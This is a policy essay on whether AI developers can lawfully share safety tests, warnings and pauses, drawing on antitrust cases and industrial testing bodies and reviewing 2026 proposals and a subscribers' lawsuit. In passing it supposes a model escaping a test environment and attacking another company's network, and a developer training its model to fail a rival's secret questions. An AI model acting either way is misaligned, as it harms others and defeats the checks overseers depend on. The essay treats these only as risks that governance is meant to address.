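The government alleged that the carmakers had also agreed not to fit or advertise a new device until all of them were ready. Under such an agreement, no company could compete for customers with a cleaner car or show regulators what was possible. In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside manufacturers. This approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers met the earlier date with their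 own designs.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They promised not to agree on when to install pollution devices, and to license their existing patents for free. They also had to stop exchanging confidential technical information about pollution control, so the settlement ended some potentially useful sharing along with the alleged agreement to delay.

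AI developers could misuse joint testing in the same way, for example by agreeing not to adopt an expensive safeguard until all of them were ready. California could challenge the carmakers' misleading claims because outside manufacturers had working devices. Independent evaluators could provide similar evidence about AI safeguards if their contracts let them publish.

### Agreements to delay a model

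Agreeing to hold back a model is the most dangerous form of cooperation legally, because a court could see it as a limit on output. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work after a model shows a dangerous ability:

- **Each developer decides for itself.** This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- **Developers sign a contract to pause.** A court could find this illegal per se.
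- **Developers each hire the same auditor** and promise to pause if it fails anyone's model. An independent auditor with objective tests makes this easier to defend, but one company's failure would still stop another company's work.
- **A law requires the pause.** Obeying it would not break antitrust law.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision appears to belong to the safest group because the company acted on its own test results. In contrast, OpenAI's charter promises that it will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AI better than humans at most valuable work. Felstead thinks carrying out this promise could create an illegal agreement, since the other company would presumably have to consent to the help.

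A pause is more likely to work if developers commit to it, notify each other and check that everyone has stopped. But Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that these same steps would help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be a large risk for a developer.

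### Protections in American law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects many joint projects by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. Congress passed the original version in 1984, before SEMATECH was founded, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing also owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. In the earlier example, they would owe $200 million instead of $600 million.

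The Act covers research, testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint facility for AI evaluations should qualify. It does not cover agreements to divide a market or restrict how members sell their products. Felstead concludes that the Act probably wouldn't protect an agreed pause. He also notes that the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to people making or performing a contract, so informal sharing may not qualify.

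In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. The Standards Authority could therefore qualify if it gave smaller developers a fair say, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they did there.

Government supervision can provide stronger protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to stock exchanges' fixed commissions, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power over them. An AI body modelled on FINRA might get similar protection if Congress put it under a regulator. The Standards Authority is unlikely to get it, because it is planned without government oversight.

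Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. It may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. In 2000 it gave a favourable answer to EPRI, the utilities' research institute, about a plan for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats. A favourable answer doesn't stop the department from changing its mind or a customer from suing. Felstead suspects that AI developers haven't asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

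In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In those guidelines, issued in 2000, the agencies promised not to challenge most joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. With six comparable AI developers, that promise could have covered a joint project by up to three of them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, according to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into such cooperation but do not seem to have issued new guidelines.

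### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the research law, because it exempts some exchanges from antitrust law altogether. Companies may share signs of a cyber threat, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would probably cover a warning that a model had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's network, but probably not a finding that a model gives good advice on growing biological viruses, because that does not concern a threat to a computer system.

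The exemption may not last, because Congress has extended the law only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in July the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version. A draft AI bill from June would also renew the law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Developers can't sensibly build a permanent exchange on an exemption that Congress keeps extending for short periods.

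### Felstead's remedies

Felstead argues that most joint safety testing is probably legal already, but that uncertainty discourages companies from trying it. He proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the research law to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
- It could pass an exemption for information about dangerous AI models, like the one for cyber threats.
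- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines with a "safe harbour" for AI safety research, meaning a description of projects they would not challenge.
- The Justice Department could invite developers to ask for advance reviews.

New guidelines would be the quickest to introduce, but they would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. An exemption for information sharing would give developers more certainty without letting them agree to hold back products. Amending the research law to allow pauses is harder to justify, because officials would have to distinguish real safety pauses from those that use safety as an excuse to spend less on competing.

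There is little evidence that legal fears have prevented much testing. Felstead quotes Anthropic's requests for clearer rules and suggests that legal fears may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only released models in 2025. But the two companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other. They went ahead with that testing, and with the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, without any change in the law. Legal uncertainty probably matters most for pauses and for detailed exchanges about unreleased models.

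### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Amodei made this a public dispute on 12 September 2026 by calling for developers to slow down together. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as saying that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

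On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. He cited airlines as a precedent, according to Bloomberg's report (republished by NDTV Profit as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Airlines pool flight data and still compete for passengers, so the comparison supports sharing incident reports. But airlines that agreed to fly less would be breaking the law, so it doesn't support an agreed slowdown.

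Amodei and Lehane may therefore both be right. Developers can probably compare test methods without an antitrust waiver but would need one to agree on a slower pace. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that several antitrust experts told Reuters existing law already allows coordination to prevent a catastrophe. They pointed to an earlier government statement that companies may share cybersecurity information, which is good support for exchanging warnings but not for delaying products.

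Ferguson responded the same day as Lehane's briefing. Speaking for himself, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, and compared such requests to "moat digging". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and treated their near-weekly releases as a healthy sign. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had also accused the leading developers of forming a cartel, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

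This charge of regulatory capture depends on the combination Ferguson described. If the leading developers only slowed down, their competitors could catch up, but if regulation also held those competitors back, the leaders would gain. That is a good reason to consider the two requests together. The charge is much weaker against a narrow exemption that lets any developer share warnings about dangerous models.

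Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed something close to that. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It was reportedly part of the annual defence bill by mid-September (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had also sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request.

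### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

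The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, because several executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything. They would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them. Even so, the case gives developers reason to be careful about what they say when announcing joint safety work.

Shared testing could probably continue even if the subscribers won their lawsuit. According to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they want the court to ban joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates, but let each company take its own safety measures.

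### The European position

European law draws a similar line. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over their work with Daimler on AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The three had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the agreement. The Commission did not object to them designing a common filler neck for the AdBlue tank or discussing quality standards for the liquid.

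The European Union automatically exempts some joint research from competition law, but competing partners generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The leading AI developers' combined share could easily exceed that, and they would then have to show that the project's benefits justified any harm to competition. Fladgate reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, plans to invite developers to discuss how the EU could help them "pace the frontier", but such an invitation would not exempt them from competition law.

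### Arrangements from low to high legal risk

No court seems to have ruled on any of these arrangements between AI developers, so this ranking under American law is a judgement based on the statutes and older cases.

| Legal risk | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | A developer delays its own model or publishes its own test software | It makes no agreement with a competitor |
| Low | Cross-testing of released models, or warnings passed through a broker | The companies reveal little about their commercial plans |
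| Low to moderate | A joint test facility | The research law should cover it, if members remain free to do their own tests |
| Moderate | Direct exchange of results on unreleased models | Results can reveal launch dates and product plans |
| Moderate to high | A standard with certificates that customers expect | The founders could use it to shut out rivals |
| High | A shared auditor whose findings stop several developers' work | One company's failure limits another's output |
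| Very high | A direct agreement to delay releases or cap capabilities | A court might refuse to consider the safety benefits |

The capability limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed would belong in the last row if developers agreed on them privately.

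## Which arrangement fits which part of AI testing

Competition law leaves AI developers fairly free to share tests and warnings. Their choice of arrangement therefore depends mainly on who would hold the secrets, who would pay and who would see the results. Companies in other industries settled these matters in very different ways.

### How the industrial cases compare

| Case | Who held the secret | Who paid | Who saw the results | Penalty | How long a result lasted |
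|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The sponsor | The sponsor | The regulator; doctors saw part | No approval for the drug | Usually as long as the drug was on sale |
| Airliners | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA, if the manufacturer told it | No certificate for the design | Until the design changed |
| Electrical goods (UL) | The manufacturer | Insurers, later manufacturers | UL; the public saw only a label | Loss of the label | While the goods matched the sample |
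| Crash tests (IIHS) | Nobody, since the tests are public | Insurers | Everyone | A bad rating | Until a redesign or a harder test |
| Animal tests (eTOX) | Lhasa, a charity | Drug companies and the EU | Members, with some structures hidden | None | Indefinitely for the same compound |
| Flight data (ASIAS) | MITRE, a non-profit | The FAA | Members, mostly as averages | None | Until traffic or procedures changed |
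| Chemicals in Europe | The first company to test | All companies that registered the chemical | The agency and paying companies | No right to sell | Decades, with payment for 12 years |
| Pesticides in America | The first company to test | That company, then its rivals | The regulator and much of the public | Loss of registration | Decades, with payment for 15 years |
| Reactors (INPO) | INPO and the operator | Operators | The operator, its insurer and the NRC | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, suspension | About two years |
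| Stockbrokers (FINRA) | The firm and FINRA | Member firms | FINRA; the public saw its rulings | Fines and expulsion | One to four years |
| Responsible Care | Each company | Each company | The trade association | Almost none before 2005 | Three years per certificate from 2005 |
| Chip machines (SEMATECH) | Each member kept its own methods | Members and the US government | Members first | None | Until the next generation of machines |
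| Pipe inspectors (EPRI) | EPRI | Nuclear utilities | Inspectors and utilities | No certificate | Years, if the inspector's skill lasted |

Most of these results stay useful for years, but an AI result can be out of date within months. The malathion studies that two pesticide companies fought over cost roughly $225,000 each, or about $1,250 a month over 15 years. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and newer models were on sale within six months, so the trial cost more than $300,000 for each month before they appeared. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trial's design will stay useful after the models it tested are replaced. For the same reason, AI developers would gain more from sharing tests than from sharing results.

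The most hazardous part of AI testing has no close precedent among the industries in the table, because none of their tests would be dangerous if made public. Anyone can read how car insurers crash-test cars, and a leaked pipe sample would only spoil an exam. But a leaked set of questions about making a virus more infectious could help an attacker.

Penalties mattered most where a company spent more on safety than it gained, as with reducing pollution under Responsible Care. Drug companies and airlines shared data without the threat of penalties because they got useful data in return.

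### Who should write which test

In a January 2025 memo, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest choosing the developer of an evaluation in two steps, using eight criteria in total (nine according to the abstract). The first step is to find out who could do the work, based on expertise in the danger, expertise in the testing method, security clearance, access to the model and money. The second is to choose among them by asking who would be quickest, who has the strongest reason to prevent the harm, and whether anyone else could verify the work.

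Thurnherr and colleagues apply the method to three examples. They recommend that a government institute write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information and deep access to the model. For trials of whether a model helps people use public information to make such weapons, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. They recommend the same arrangement for hacking tests that need only black-box access.

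The criteria can conflict, and the memo doesn't say how to weigh them. For example, a developer is often the quickest tester of its own model but also the least independent. The memo also assumes that trials with human participants would be fairly cheap, but Active Site's trial makes this hard to believe. A government that followed this advice might fund several trials, each too small to settle anything, when one large trial would be more useful.

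Different organisations can also supply different parts of the same evaluation. A government institute could write the questions while the developer provides the computing power and an outside evaluator runs the test. It therefore makes sense to choose an arrangement for each part separately.

### Matching arrangements to parts

**Hazardous test items** belong with a broker, such as a government institute or, for fixed sets of questions, a secure enclave. EPRI guards its cracked pipes similarly, but questions are easier to copy, so the broker would have to run the model on computers the developer doesn't control. Few people could check the questions for mistakes, which is a good reason for a second group of cleared experts to review them. Much biology testing doesn't need this protection. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory methods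 requires no security clearance.

**Test software** is easy to share by giving it away, as the AI Security Institute does. **Isolated environments** would suit a joint facility like SEMATECH. Engineers would have to adapt a common environment for each developer, though, because AI developers connect their models to different tools, whereas SEMATECH's members all bought the same machines. One mistake in the common environment could also let several developers' models escape.

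**Computing power** offers the smallest savings, because each new model needs its own runs. The developer should pay for it, as drug companies pay for their own trials, and an outside body should set the minimum amount. The FDA can recommend a number of trials because it has long experience of how much evidence is enough, but AI evaluators have no similar rule of thumb. If a test runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could study the evaluator's methods. Secret tests would be better run on computers rented elsewhere, if the developer will let its model run on them.

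**Expert staff** could move between developers on loan, as they do between nuclear plants, to write standards and test released models. Independent evaluators with permanent teams are a safer choice for unreleased models, but they have to compete for staff with developers, who, as Frazier notes, offer high salaries and the chance to work on the most advanced systems.

**Access to unreleased models** is the hardest part to secure through voluntary agreements. The best solution would be to give approved evaluators a legal right to it. Aviation regulators can insist on seeing test data, but American AI developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model. Until that changes, a government institute could negotiate access for outside evaluators, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, so that they depend less on a developer's goodwill. Developers can reasonably object that every new evaluator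 is another possible source of leaks, which is an argument for giving only a few evaluators the deepest access.

**Results** should go in full to an auditor or regulator, and a summary should be made public. Each test should be registered in advance so that missing results are noticeable. Developers could also pool masked results, as drug companies did in eTOX. However, masking might not hide much among so few developers, and details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

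**Incident reports** need to go to a body that keeps them confidential and has no power to punish, like the one NASA runs for pilots. A law protects those pilots, but no similar law seems to cover a developer that admits its model attacked another company. Confidentiality would also keep the public from learning about incidents, so the body should have to tell the government about the most serious ones.

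### One biology test under three arrangements

Suppose developers A and B each have an unreleased model. A has spent $400,000 on a secret test of 200 questions about working with viruses, and treats any score above 65% as dangerous. With their filters off, A's model would score 62% and B's would score 71%. All these figures are invented.

| Arrangement | What A learns | What B learns | What others learn |
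|---|---|---|---|
| A tests its own model in-house | Its own score and answers | Nothing | Whatever A publishes |
| A broker tests both models | Its own score | Its own score, and that it is above the limit | The broker sees everything; a regulator could learn which models passed |
| A tests B's model directly | B's score and all its answers | The questions, if it keeps a record, and whatever A tells it | Whatever A and B agree to publish |

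If A tests only its own model, the more dangerous model goes unexamined unless B writes its own test, and B's model might pass that test if the questions missed the relevant skills. Nobody outside A could check A's result either. With 200 questions, luck alone can easily move a score by three points, so 62% is not comfortably below the limit.

A broker would discover that B's model was over the limit in time for B to strengthen its safeguards. It could tell B which broad subjects caused the high score without revealing the questions. It shouldn't publish the average of 66.5%, because A could use its own 62% to work out B's score. The main drawback is that a break-in at the broker could expose the questions and both models' results.

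Under cross-testing, A would also discover the danger in B's model, but A would see 200 answers from a competitor's unreleased product and could guess that a launch was near. B might record the questions and train its next model to fail them. B could test A's model in return with its own questions, which would give A a second opinion on its 62% result.

The broker is the best choice here because both the questions and the models are secret. Cross-testing makes more sense for released models. In-house testing makes more sense for checks during training, when a developer may need an answer the same day. A laboratory trial with harmless tasks, like Active Site's, doesn't need a broker to protect its contents, so developers could split the cost and publish the result.

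### A simulation of secret tests

Keeping questions secret could unintentionally change what the scores mean. In October 2026, Dave and colleagues explored this with a simulation of six imaginary AI companies over 40 rounds of about a month each. Each company divided its budget between research, safety and product work. An evaluator published scores on up to 13 benchmarks, and customers, funders, a regulator and the press responded to them. Language models made the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator in ten runs of each version, and fixed rules made them in another 50.

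Dave and colleagues mainly compared a market with only public benchmarks to one with only private ones. They measured the gap between a company's score on a benchmark and how well its model served the customers whose needs that benchmark most closely matched. When language models made the decisions, the gap was smaller in the private market on ten benchmarks and larger on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When fixed rules made the decisions, the gap was smaller in the private market on nine.

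This is because the simulation assumes private questions measure a slightly different mixture of skills from public ones. In a simplified example, a model has skill levels of 70 in reasoning and 40 in medical knowledge. A public benchmark that weights reasoning at 0.35 and knowledge at 0.65 gives it 50.5. If the private version weights them equally, the model scores 55 without being any more useful to a doctor. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the secrecy, the gap did not widen consistently on any benchmark.

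Something similar could happen in safety testing if scores on a private biology test depended more on general reasoning than on laboratory knowledge. Evaluators could check for this by giving both public and private questions to a few models trained on neither.

In a second comparison, the evaluator charged companies for each submission, let them keep the best of several scores and sold them early access to new benchmarks. If a company submitted ten equally good versions of a model, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level on average, purely by luck. This business model made the market slightly more concentrated in 30 pairs of runs with fixed rules, but slightly less concentrated in two pairs with language models. Neither result is statistically convincing, so it remains unclear from the simulation whether it matters who pays the evaluator.

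The simulation has more basic limits. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights themselves, and never prompted the companies to game the private tests. When they counted only customers who cared most about safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation also leaves out consortia, standards bodies and the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it isn't a basis for choosing among the main proposals for organising AI testing.

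### A consortium or a ratings body

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would set standards, advise governments and certify evaluators to test for particular dangers. The body could also assign evaluators to the most advanced models, so that developers couldn't pick lenient ones, and set fees that make it worthwhile for some evaluators to specialise in each danger. Developers could join, but perhaps without a say in its decisions.

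The pollution audits in Gujarat support assigning evaluators. But the law already required those plants to accept an auditor, while the consortium would depend on developers' cooperation. Setting fees would probably require an exception from antitrust law, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. They also want the consortium to coordinate the response when an evaluator finds a dangerous ability. That response could include a pause, which is legally the riskiest kind of agreement between competitors.

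Some developers argue that their unreleased models are too novel and secret for outsiders to test well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects sensitive nuclear sites. That comparison answers the secrecy concern well, but governments accepted those inspections by treaty, and AI has no such treaty. Who would pay for the proposed consortium is also unsettled, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that it could turn into a lobby for its members. They suggest it could start with a few evaluators and one willing developer, which seems much more achievable than a worldwide body.

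Frazier wants a body to publish ratings of AI models, as the car insurers do for cars. He suggests three sources of money: insurers, if a market for AI insurance develops; a trust funded by the largest developers; or a guaranteed share of the Federal Reserve's income, like the one that supports the American consumer finance regulator. A trust that earned 4% a year would need $500 million to spend $20 million annually. Developers would have to pay that in advance, but they couldn't then cut off the money in response to a bad rating.

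A ratings body would work best for released models and for harms that customers care about, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. It would do less about the risk of biological weapons, since few customers would switch chatbots to reduce it.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025, they estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and regularly move them between developers. Even at the lower figure, five developers could pay for 26 trials a year as expensive as Active Site's, so a shortage of qualified people would limit the fund's work long before a shortage of money did.

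The proposed fund has the best evidence behind it because it closely resembles the Gujarat experiment, which made auditors more honest. But the experiment also had repeat measurements and a regulator that could close a plant, and the fund would have neither. The formula for contributions also needs work. It depends on capital spending, so a developer that rents its computing power could pay almost nothing.

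Other proposals rely on government-licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest American developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of the White House Accord letting companies choose auditors who have no government licence, arguing that licensing systems have problems of their own. Licensing can be slow, but the Gujarat results are strong evidence against letting companies choose their own auditors. A government could license the verifiers and a pooled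 fund could assign and pay them, which would combine the better parts of both plans.

The Cato Institute also reports a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises under the Accord. The Accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, so this could give it some force. But a company could keep its promise by hiring an undemanding auditor. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). The equivalent federal bills had not become law by late November 2026.

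AI Frontiers would prefer compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose its own money. The history of boiler inspection supports this reasoning, but the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The total expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million, so the insurer has little reason to pay for expensive tests.

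Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be worldwide and affect many parties at once, which makes them much harder to insure than car crashes. Compulsory insurance would therefore help most with moderate and fairly frequent losses, such as those from hacking. For rarer disasters, insurers would need to rely on an industry body's inspections, as nuclear insurers do.

### Self-regulation and shared warnings

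Mark proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI under a government agency. Each developer would have a seat on its board, and the agency would approve the independent directors. Safety staff on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules, and industry funding would let the organisation pay market wages. With six developers on the board, it would need at least seven independent directors for outsiders to hold a majority, as they do on FINRA's board.

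Critics worry that the industry would control such a body. Mark replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be more open. That is a fair argument for preferring the organisation to the status quo, but it doesn't show that the organisation would do better than a well-funded public agency. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. INPO and FINRA support this view, since each has a powerful federal regulator behind it.

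Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends INPO as a model because AI companies, like nuclear operators, can suffer for each other's mistakes. American public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The article concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms. INPO also knows where every commercial reactor is, while an AI inspector might never hear about a model that a developer uses only internally.

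Joining an information-sharing centre would require much less of developers than accepting inspections. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI testing, though they disclose this and RAND arranged independent reviews. The ranking also reflects opinions and doesn't measure whether sharing information prevents attacks.

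Aviation provides better evidence that such a centre can find faults no single company would notice. The collision over Washington also showed that collecting the data isn't enough. An AI centre would need staff whose job was to look for new dangers, and a way to warn organisations that hadn't joined.
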